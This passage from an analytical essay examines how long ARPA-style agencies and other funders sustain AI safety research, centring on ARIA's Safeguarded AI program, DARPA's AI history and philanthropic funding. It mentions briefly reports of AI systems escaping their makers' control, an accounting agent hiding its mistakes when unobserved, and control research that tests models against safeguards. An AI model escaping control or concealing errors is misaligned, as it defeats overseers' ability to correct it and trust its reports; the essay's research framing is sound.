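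The dates for ARPA-H clearly fit that hostile combination. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when they created it in 2022, and Republicans held all three in 2025 and 2026. It kept its $1.5 billion budget through both years. Lewis's results suggest that its risk of abolition will fall in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress and the government is divided again. But ARPA-H will then be almost five years old and entering the age range in which Carpenter and Lewis found the highest risk.

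The ARPA-style agencies themselves also don't provide a reliable estimate of the risk of closure. In the table, years of operation are counted to December 2026, and HSARPA's loss of most of its research money in 2006 counts as a closure.

| Agencies counted | Years of operation | Closures | Average yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, ARPA-E, ARPA-H, ARIA and SPRIND | About 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
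| Those five and HSARPA | About 105 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| Those six, ATP and ATP's successor | About 130 | 3 | 2.3% | 79% |
| All of the above except DARPA | About 60 | 3 | 5% | 60% |

The top row counts only agencies that still exist, which was Kaufman's mistake. The lower rows depend on whether ATP, which relied less on program managers, belongs in the group, and on whether DARPA's long survival is evidence about agencies without a defense budget. All four rows leave out agencies that never received enough money to start.

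ARPA-E's record alone can't establish the yearly risk of abolition either. An agency with a 2% yearly risk has a 71% chance of lasting 17 years, as ARPA-E has. That chance is still 42% if the risk is 5%, and about 17% if it is 10%. A yearly risk between 2% and 5% seems a sensible working assumption for an established ARPA-style agency with a statute, but it is a judgment based on loosely comparable cases.

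The more serious gap for researchers is that none of the agency closure studies measures redirection. A dataset like Lewis's would record nothing at ARPA-H for 2025, even though the administration fired its director and the agency ended several programs that year. In a hypothetical example, an agency has a 4% chance of closing each year, and a line of research there has a separate 12% chance of ending each year because new leaders prefer something else. The agency then has a 66% chance of lasting ten years, but the research has only a 19% chance.

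## AI safety programs at ARPA-style agencies and how long they last

ARIA's main AI safety program, Safeguarded AI, has kept its £59 million budget. But within two years of the program's start, ARIA had canceled one of its three parts and dropped the second stage of another, and the program's first director had handed over to a colleague. No change of government seems to have caused any of this. AI safety programs at ARPA-style agencies usually last three to five years, so a ten-year effort needs several new approvals even if politics plays no part.

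### The case for mathematical guarantees

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad," was one of ARIA's first eight program directors. He joined in October 2023, according to ARIA's *Our team*, and published his plan for the program four months later. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) argues that the usual ways of checking an AI system cannot establish that it is safe. Developers give the system a fixed set of test questions, or ask skilled users to provoke it into doing something harmful. Either method can uncover a problem, but finding none is weak evidence that the system is safe in situations nobody tried.

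Testing is also a slow way to show that a failure is rare. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that an AI controller causes fewer than one blackout per million hours, an operator would need about three million hours, or 340 years, without a blackout. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

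Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition in a defined set, including conditions nobody has tested. In simplified form, it is:

For every starting condition c in the set C, P(harm | c) ≤ p.

For a power grid, C might contain every combination of demand and weather that engineers consider possible, and p might be one in a million.

He proposed to obtain such guarantees with a "gatekeeper" built with the help of advanced AI. AI systems and human experts would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm. Developers would then train an AI controller to run the grid, and another AI would search for a proof that the controller avoids harm as defined. A small, separately verified program would check the proof. In situations where the proof failed for the main controller, a more cautious backup could take over.

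No one has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is extremely hard. In the same way, anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how to solve it. The weak point is the model of the grid. If the engineers forget that a heat wave can disable several power lines at once, the power may still fail even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, so the models had to be readable as well as precise.

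### A four-year program for a ten-year problem

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to spend £59 million over four years. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027, after about three and a half years. Dalrymple divided the program into three parts, each meant to answer an objection from skeptics.

| Part | Objection | Original plan | Since 2025 |
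|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can define safety mathematically in the real world | A shared language for models, a proof checker and tools for human reviewers | Continues with a larger budget |
| Machine learning | Provably safe AI would be uncompetitive | One nonprofit would receive £18 million to adapt advanced AI models | Canceled |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | Trials in areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | First stage continues; cybersecurity replaced the second |

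The program was never long enough to complete the research. Dalrymple hoped that countries would agree to use very powerful AI only inside such safeguards. He used a simple game-theory model to estimate when they might agree, based on how long the research would take and what share of unrestricted AI's economic value the safeguarded version could deliver. He thought people at the time expected the research to take 30 years and the safeguarded version to deliver 3% of that value. A successful program would persuade them that the figures were 13 years and 6%, while the true figures might be 10 years and 20%.

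These figures are one person's assumptions, but they show that he expected ARIA's money to pay for a demonstration convincing enough to attract funding for the longer effort.

### What ARIA canceled and reshaped

ARIA ended the machine-learning part first. It had paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for a single £18 million grant, with a deadline of October 1, 2025 (ARIA, 2025). Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on November 28, he recalled that the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the idea on a call.

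ARIA avoided spending £18 million on work its own director no longer thought worthwhile, as supporters of the ARPA model intend. The applicants fared much worse, since a research group could have spent months designing an organization to do this work for several years, then lost the opportunity after a few conversations it had no part in.

ARIA moved £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget, to tooling. In early 2026 it also canceled the second stage of the applications part, a competition that would have funded full-scale trials. The first stage had nine teams, according to *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025). ARIA let their projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

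ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* program page. The project teams use AI to write proofs that important software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. More teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, a publicly funded innovation network. The winners work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

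The leadership also changed in early 2026, when Dalrymple became a technical adviser after about two and a half years as director. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, succeeded him. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presented the handover as normal for programs that are "designed to outlive their founders." It went very smoothly because Ammann knew the teams and left the tooling contracts unchanged.

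In mid-October 2026, ARIA still listed Ammann as director. By December 2, its program page listed no director and gave no explanation. The omission is weak evidence that Ammann has left, but if ARIA needs a replacement, the program will have had three directors before its planned end.

### Technical and political reasons

The main reason for the changes was technical. Dalrymple had planned for ARIA to pay for training AI systems to write proofs and mathematical models, but general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that he thought they would probably acquire most of these skills anyway. As an example of this progress, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

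ARIA also cited the behavior of AI companies as a reason. Dalrymple's plan had assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI systems off the open market, which would lead customers in sensitive industries to want a safeguarded version. ARIA concluded in early 2026 that this assumption was false. If attackers can easily obtain powerful AI, protecting the systems they might attack becomes more urgent than offering a safer product.

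Ammann also gave a political reason. She judged that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, so she gave priority to making society more resilient. That judgment removed the original purpose of the demonstration. But a new government did not redirect the agency. Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, held office from the program's early weeks until July 2026, two months after Ammann published the new plan.

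This is ARIA's own account, and an agency has reason to say that AI improved faster than it expected rather than that it chose the wrong plan, though both could be true. Dalrymple's unflattering admission that he would probably have rejected every applicant makes the account more believable. Outside AI, ARIA (2026) also planned a £13.45 million competition to "pivot funding" in its research on climate tipping points, so the agency seems generally ready to change course.

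### Is it still AI safety research?

In its 2025–26 annual report, ARIA said its revised AI programs were "staying true to their original intent." That is a fair description of the tooling. The teams still want to describe systems that contain neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, and prove limits on how those systems behave. The cybersecurity work is also useful for safety, because a program with a valid security proof resists every attack the proof covers. One of the eight projects is meant to contain AI agents.

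But proving that an AI system will behave is harder than proving that a firewall works. Programmers don't write a neural network's behavior line by line as they do a firewall's, and its job may be much vaguer than a firewall's, such as running a power grid well. Dalrymple planned to tackle this harder problem in practice, but ARIA has dropped both the grant that would have trained provable AI controllers and the competition that would have tested them at full scale. The program is still AI safety research in a broad sense, but someone who joined it to verify AI controllers may find little left to apply for.

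The teams that ARIA still funds under its Safeguarded AI program have fairly short contracts. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists nine research awards for the program signed from July to early September 2025, worth £14.8 million in total. They last 3 to 42 months, with a median of 27. The 42-month award, to the software research group Ink & Switch, runs until January 2029, a year after the program should end. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, teams building the proof infrastructure and the tools for reviewers would face a decision after 12 months on whether they could continue.

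### Other programs at ARIA, DARPA and IARPA

ARIA also funds a related program, Scaling Trust, which is developing ways for AI agents to deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* gives the program's budget as nearly £50 million, and the agency opened the first competition in February 2026. In the few months of 2025 covered by the list of contracts, ARIA also made ten smaller awards for research on mathematics and safe AI, totalling £2.9 million, with a median length of 12 months.

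The United States has funded this kind of research for longer, through DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does similar work for the intelligence agencies. In 2018, DARPA promised more than $2 billion for AI under its AI Next campaign, but only part of that concerned safety or reliability. DARPA budgets for individual programs year by year and, unlike ARIA, seldom announces a single total.

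| Program | Aim | Start | Planned length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (DARPA) | Prove that vehicle software resists hackers | 2012 | About 4.5 years | Ended around 2017; CASE and then PROVERS continued the work |
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | Make AI systems explain their decisions | 2017 | 4 years | Ended in 2021 with no direct successor |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | Guarantee the safety of vehicles that use machine learning | 2018 | 4 years | DARPA announced a related program, ANSR, in 2022 |
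| TrojAI (IARPA) | Detect hidden tampering in AI models | 2019 | Several phases | Extended from image models to language models; still active in 2024 |
| GARD (DARPA) | Defend AI against inputs designed to fool it | 2020 | 4 years | Ended around 2024; SABER began in 2025 |
| AIQ (DARPA) | Find mathematical ways to predict when AI will work | 2024 | About 3 years | Too recent to have a successor |

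None of the finished programs in the table is known to have ended early, so the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI was unusual, at least in how abruptly it stopped. But even a program that ends on time leaves its researchers without funding unless the agency starts another that needs them.

The successors also have different goals. GARD's teams looked for general defenses against attacks such as a sticker that makes an AI system misread a road sign. SABER pays specialists to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses. A team that was good at building defenses might not be suited to that work.

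HACMS is the most encouraging case. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, started the program at DARPA, and two other managers ran it after she left. Its teams put mathematically verified software on drones and a helicopter, then let professional hackers attack them. Ammann recounts that the most important verified component, a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood the attacks. DARPA then funded two more programs that made such proofs easier to produce. This line of research has lasted more than a decade, although DARPA plans only a few years at a time.

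### How DARPA twice withdrew from AI

DARPA was the most important funder of early AI research. The agency has lasted, but its support for the field has been much less steady.

The first withdrawal came in the 1970s, and people often blame the 1969 Mansfield Amendment, which required defense research to have a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. AI laboratories had been working on broad problems such as vision, reasoning and language, and much of this work was hard to justify under that rule.

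The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. The strict wording applied for only one year before Congress replaced it with a much looser test that left the judgment to the secretary of defense. In 1971, after the change, DARPA began a five-year, $15 million program to make computers understand speech. The hardest period for AI researchers began in 1975, when George Heilmeier became director and demanded clear tests and military uses. By then many people were also disappointed with the field's results.

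DARPA's speech program shows that a good result may do little to protect a research field. DARPA had asked for a system that could understand sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10% error, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met that target in 1976. DARPA still declined to fund a follow-on program, partly because Harpy worked only with a very restricted set of sentences. The agency did not return to large-scale speech research until the mid-1980s.

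The amendment probably contributed to the cuts by making managers wary of research without an obvious military use, and that wariness could outlast the legal wording. But the amendment alone cannot explain the cuts, because DARPA's own leaders made the decisions that hurt AI most.

The second withdrawal had even less to do with elections. In 1983, under Ronald Reagan, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend $600 million over five years on faster computers and AI. The AI was meant to drive a military vehicle, assist fighter pilots and help commanders manage a battle. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate that DARPA spent about $1 billion extra on computing over the following decade.

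In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that AI was close to a breakthrough, took over DARPA's computing office. He cut its AI funding sharply, and the agency shifted its emphasis to high-performance computing. DARPA was the main funder of AI research, and its priorities changed because one official replaced another, while Reagan was still president. The Strategic Computing Initiative continued for several more years.

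Schwartz had reasons for his doubts. The self-driving vehicle was slow and easily confused by shadows, and companies selling AI software were failing to deliver what they promised. But some of the work proved useful soon afterward. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the military used an AI planning system to schedule the transport of troops and supplies, and DARPA's leaders later said it had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI. Even if they exaggerated, DARPA had cut AI funding shortly before one of the field's best results.

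### Ten years of research in stages

The table shows how many programs and managers a ten-year effort would go through. These counts hold if the first manager starts on the first day, each program begins as soon as the previous one ends, and every manager serves a full term. ARIA's directors serve three years, with a possible two-year extension.

| Arrangement | Programs | New funding decisions | Managers | Changes of manager |
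|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA: 3.5-year programs, three-year posts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| ARIA: five-year programs, posts extended to five years | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ARPA-H: five-year programs, three-year posts | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| DARPA: four-year programs, four-year posts | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Real programs change managers more often than this. HACMS had three managers in about four and a half years. A director also uses part of the first term to design the program, as Dalrymple did for roughly nine months before research began. That leaves little more than two years of a three-year term to manage the work.

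A research team must get through more funding decisions than the program does. The median Safeguarded AI award lasts 27 months, so a team would need five awards to cover ten years. A team that depended on ARIA's smaller one-year awards would need ten.

Suppose an effort faces two new funding decisions and three changes of manager, as in the first row, and has an 80% chance of surviving each. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.8^5, or about 33%. For an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an 87% chance of surviving each event. With one funding decision and one change of manager, as in the second row, its chance at the original 80% is 64%. These calculations assume the events are independent, but a new manager may also decide on the next program, which would leave fewer separate risks.

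The 33% is based on the assumptions that the government never changes and nobody closes the agency, so ministers and presidents add to the danger. Under these assumptions, ordinary turnover threatens the research more than abolition does, since an agency with even a 5% yearly risk of abolition has a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

An agency can improve a program's odds of lasting by extending a good manager's term, or by choosing a successor from inside the program, as ARIA did with Ammann. Researchers can help their work last by producing something the next program can use, which is probably why the work behind HACMS lasted. Australian researchers had finished the main proof for seL4 in 2009, three years before HACMS began, and made the code public in 2014, so each new DARPA program could build on it.

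Safeguarded AI's tooling could play the same role, since ARIA requires it to be open for others to use by default. But someone has to maintain the software, and Ammann lists who will do so after 2027 as one of the program's open questions.

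## Funding a decade of AI safety research through agencies that may change course

Researchers who need ten years of support for AI safety work can seek funders beyond a single ARPA-style agency. But one election can change several public funders at once, and much of the private money for AI safety depends on the share prices of AI companies.

### The odds with one funder and with three

Suppose a research effort needs three consecutive programs at one agency, so the agency must renew it twice. If each renewal has a 70% chance, after allowing for a new director, a smaller budget or disappointing results, the effort has a 49% chance of finishing (0.7 × 0.7). If each renewal had a 90% chance, the effort would have an 81% chance.

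If three funders support the effort, and each independently has a 60% chance of still paying after ten years, the chance that all three have dropped out by then is 0.4³, or about 6%. The chance that at least one remains is therefore about 94%, but the chance that all three remain is only about 22%.

The relevant figure depends on how much money the work needs. A few mathematicians could probably continue on a third of their budget. A team that trains large AI models might need all three funders, and its chance of keeping full funding would then be 22%, compared with 60% if a single funder paid for everything.

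The 94% also assumes that the funders' decisions are independent. Suppose instead that one election affects all three, and that it is equally likely to produce a friendly or a hostile government. Each funder has a 90% chance of lasting under a friendly government and a 30% chance under a hostile one, so its overall chance is still 60%. In the last column of the table, one funder is in a country where that election has no effect.

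| Funders still paying after ten years | Independent | One election affects all three | One election affects two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 94% | 83% | 90% |
| At least two | 65% | 59% | 63% |
| All three | 22% | 38% | 27% |

When three funders share an election, the chance of losing all of them nearly triples, from 6% to 17%. Moving one funder abroad reverses more than half of that increase. A team that needs all three funders is better off when the funders share an election, because all three are then more likely to survive.

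Public funders share risks like this. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, one bill funds the National Science Foundation, the White House science office and the Commerce Department, which runs the government's AI testing center. ARPA-E, ARPA-H and DARPA are funded through three other bills, but the same president oversees all these agencies. In Britain, ARIA, UKRI and the AI Security Institute were all under DSIT when Andy Burnham closed the department in July 2026.

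### How steady other funders have been

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI act as people intend. The project started with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was about £450,000. The institute promised to open another round in summer 2026.

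It did not keep that promise. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* told applicants that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The closure of DSIT a few weeks earlier may have contributed, but nothing published links the two. Any research group that had planned its year around the summer round lost that chance at funding.

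The US AI Safety Institute has changed much more. It mainly tests AI systems and funds little outside research, so its history is better evidence of how stable public AI safety work is than of how stable grants are. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the Biden-era institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center then lost two directors in 2026. The administration fired the first within days of hiring him in April. The second resigned after three months, although *Scoop* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Axios the appointment was always meant to be temporary.

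By November the center had been renamed again and had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports critics' fears of political interference and others' view that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. The administration never abolished the center but redirected it, as happened at ARPA-H.

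Congress may give the center a firmer legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through FY2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. A president could still replace the director if the bill became law.

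Philanthropic funders are growing quickly and now give far more to AI safety than ARIA does. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list that grantmakers and researchers can correct, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding at $400 million in 2025, with $1 billion projected for 2026. Four of the listed funders together gave about $490 million in 2025 and expected to give $1.7 billion in 2026, though the list may count some money twice when one funder gives to another. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for its whole duration.

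A few rich people decide these budgets, rather than elections. Coefficient Giving has relied mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but is becoming less dependent on them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million.

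The newer donors create a different shared risk, because many of them own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next large increase in safety funding depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true chance was higher. Chen suspected that even the older donors had invested heavily in AI.

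Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had stalled. That may be true of emergency work on the next generation of models, but not of ten-year research, because a stall would give it the time it needs. Philanthropic money for AI safety is therefore likely to be most plentiful when long research has the least time to produce results. Governments therefore have good reason to keep funding long research, since their budgets depend less on AI share prices.

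AI companies also employ safety researchers and give them access to the most capable models, which few universities can offer. Their commitments have been no steadier than governments', even though companies don't face elections. A Chinese writer's commentary in Huxiu, *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), counts three safety teams that OpenAI dissolved between May 2024 and February 2026. Some of the teams' research may have continued elsewhere in OpenAI, but the researchers still had to win over new managers. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a firm commitment to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic said that the boundaries had proved less clear than it expected and that a rigid pause was unworkable.

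### Seven protections and what they cost

| Protection | Guards against | Remaining weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying up front | All four outcomes, once the team has the money | The team still needs a next grant | The agency can't easily stop a failing team |
| Multi-year awards | Defunding, and redirection that spares signed awards | Cancellation or late payment | Less money free for new ideas |
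| Agencies in several countries | All four in any one country | Reliance on one country to run the program | Slow coordination |
| Philanthropic co-funding | Defunding and withholding | Donors change their minds or lose money | Time spent raising money |
| Endowment | All four | Bad investments, or trustees with new priorities | About 25 times the yearly spending |
| Handover to a permanent institution | Abolition and redirection of the original agency | The new institution's own budget | Probably less tolerance for risk |
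| Open publication | Loss of existing results under all four | Pays no salaries | Maintenance, and possible misuse |

Paying up front gives a team the most security but fits the ARPA model worst, because a program manager needs to be able to stop the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which its Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project, monthly in arrears, if the team has submitted its milestone reports. A team that spends £200,000 evenly over a year has to find about £17,000 each month before the institute reimburses it, so a government can withhold money from the team by paying slowly.

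Full payment also reduces the number of new projects at first. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and each project costs $4 million a year for five years. If it pays yearly, it can start 25 projects now, but they will use up its next four budgets as well. If it pays in full at the start, it can begin only five a year. Either way it supports 25 projects by the fifth year, so the drop is temporary, but it hurts anyone who applies in the meantime. The NIH had a similar drop in 2025, when the White House budget office told it to fund many grants in full from a single year's budget.

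An ARPA-style agency could compromise by paying in advance for the time a team would need to wind down its work. For a team that costs $2 million a year, a six-month reserve would be $1 million. The manager could still stop the project, but the researchers would have time to publish their results and look for another funder.

Multi-year awards fit the ARPA model more easily. ARIA's contract with Ink & Switch, for example, runs a year past the planned end of Safeguarded AI. Such a contract helps only if the government honors it, and the US Department of Energy canceled hundreds of signed awards in 2025.

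The Alignment Project is the best example of funding from several countries. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as companies and philanthropists. But the British institute runs the applications, and when it decided against another round, none of its partners ran one instead. To protect the funding against a change of course by one government, at least two of the partners would need the staff to run a round alone.

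Philanthropic co-funding has worked well for some research groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the funders that committed money to FAR.AI, a safety research group, in 2025. Donors can also support a line of work from its first experiment to a large program. *Regranting in 2026* recounts that four people recommended $143,000 for a new group called Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant. The account comes from the organization that made the early grants and chose its best result to advertise, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

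An endowment would best protect researchers from the effects of elections. Paying out $10 million a year permanently requires an endowment of $250 million, at a safe spending rate of 4% a year. Paying out the same amount for only ten years requires about $81 million, if the money earns 4% a year after inflation. For a single ten-year effort, the ten-year fund is much better value.

Very large endowments may soon exist. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have said they will donate 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. AI safety will probably get only part of this money, since Pollard and Grantham-Philips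 (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, also describe plans to help workers whom AI displaces.

These charities should sell most of their AI shares. A $250 million endowment held entirely in AI shares could pay out only $2 million a year if the shares fell 80%. Britain's Wellcome Trust once had nearly all its wealth in one drug company. It sold the shares in stages between 1986 and 1995, and now pays for medical research from a broad mix of investments.

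A handover suits work that has become useful enough to need permanent staff. The US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, began as a pilot in 2024. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin would run its operations center (Jamison 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The House science committee had already voted 29 to 0 to put the resource into law. The resource is no longer a temporary pilot, but its users still depend on the foundation's yearly appropriation.

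Open publication is the cheapest protection and the only one a research team can mostly arrange itself. DARPA's later programs could build on seL4 because its creators had released the code. At the US testing center, by contrast, staff have left and publication has stopped, so some of what they learned may be lost to outsiders. Some results, such as a reliable way to get around a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to release in full, but proof checkers and methods for testing AI systems usually aren't.

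A ten-year effort with limited money should probably start with open tools to preserve past work and a second funder in another country to pay for further work. Neither requires a new law or a very large gift.

### Safety, security or reliability

A less political name might also make research easier to defend. The American center's history suggests that politicians care about the name. Lutnick dropped "safety" from it in 2025. The House bill would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and members of both parties supported that. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and the center soon changed its name again to match. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to the president's dislike of the word "artificial."

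Lutnick changed the center's work as well as its name. *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported that he told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He also told it to help American companies, and NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the center, described it as industry's main contact in government for testing. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk toward speed and competitiveness. That seems right for the center's first year, although long-term risks can become demonstrable. By September 2026, reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had led Trump himself to ask companies for a voluntary safety pact.

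Britain made a similar change with a different result. Its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and five months later it launched the Alignment Project, for research usually called AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security" and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both problems are central to AI safety, though the wording is about security. Ministers made a different argument in public, presenting alignment in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* as a way to earn public trust so that more people will use AI.

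Renaming AI safety research is fairly harmless when the people who choose the projects still want the original work, but it becomes risky when a later manager takes the new name literally. For an AI agent that manages a company's accounts, a reliability program would measure how often it makes mistakes, and a security program would test whether a criminal could take control of it. Neither would necessarily test whether the agent hides its mistakes when it expects nobody to check, which is a basic question in AI safety. A team that accepts money for "reliability" should get that question written into its milestones, so that a new manager can't drop it as irrelevant.

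DARPA programs framed as "reliability" or "assurance" research have a good record of surviving changes of government. Assured Autonomy and GARD began under Trump and continued under Biden. They also had military uses that both administrations valued, so their names may have had little to do with their survival.

### Is ten years too long?

Many people in AI safety would object that a decade is too long a horizon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI ones, even if it could have the best humans in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

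Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had raised the rate of progress to 1.7 times what it was before. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

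If Lifland and colleagues are right, an ARPA-style agency is too slow to start new work in time. A three-year program that starts now would end in late 2029, and ARIA's next group of programs will probably not begin spending until 2028. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down because they think companies are not on track to make such an AI system safe.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have revised their forecasts in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. They moved their forecast dates earlier in April, changed them only slightly in August, and moved them much earlier in November. The METR estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for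 more than one date, but not to dismiss the early one, since every revision after February has pointed to faster progress.

Their own plan also has a place for long-term research. A pause would provide the time it needs, though governments would have to use that time well. Even without a pause, people will need ways to check safety research that AI systems produce. A trustworthy proof checker or a good definition of harm would help both human and AI researchers. If AI makes research much faster, a program might do in two years what once took ten, spending more of its budget on computing and less on salaries.

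Funders can allow for the uncertainty by making each stage useful even if the next is never funded. Suppose researchers will have at least three useful years and might have ten. A three-year project produces 30 units of benefit. A ten-year project produces 100 if all the benefit comes at the end, while a staged ten-year project produces 20 after three years and 70 more at the end. Both ten-year projects need two renewals, each with a 70% chance of approval.

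| Chance of ten useful years | Three-year project | Ten-year effort, all at the end | Ten-year effort in useful stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 10 | 27 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 37 |
| 80% | 30 | 39 | 47 |

With these numbers, the staged effort beats the three-year project if the chance of ten useful years is above about 29%. Although the staged effort has a smaller total benefit than the effort that saves everything for the end, it always beats it because it produces something before the first renewal. Someone who thinks the chance is only 20% should choose the three-year project. Someone confident in the 2027 date should fund work that can start within weeks rather than any of these three. The UK institute's Challenge Fund, which aims to decide on an application in about ten weeks, is better suited to such work than a new ARPA program.

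### Research that fits three to five years

An ARPA-style program suits a problem that several teams can attack in different ways, when a test can show which approach works best. Controlling an untrustworthy AI system is a good example. One team can build safeguards while another tries to get a model made to misbehave past them, and the program manager can compare the results every few months. Tools for proving that software is secure also fit, because a proof either passes the checker or fails. The results would need retesting on each new generation of AI models, so the program should publish its tests as well as its safeguards.

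Some Alignment Project grants are of this kind. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method of training AI with more predictable outcomes than current methods. They want to know whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether predicting the outcome gives developers practical control. A manager could set milestones for both. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A program could pay for a working checker in four years, though a complete and trustworthy system may take longer.

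Other AI safety work is a poor fit for an ARPA-style agency. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behavior of AI systems. A manager who demanded a theorem every six months would probably get easy ones, so a small, long-term academic grant is a better choice. Testing every new AI model, maintaining proof software and keeping records of accidents are jobs with no natural end. Such an agency could invent the methods for these jobs, but a permanent institution should carry them out.
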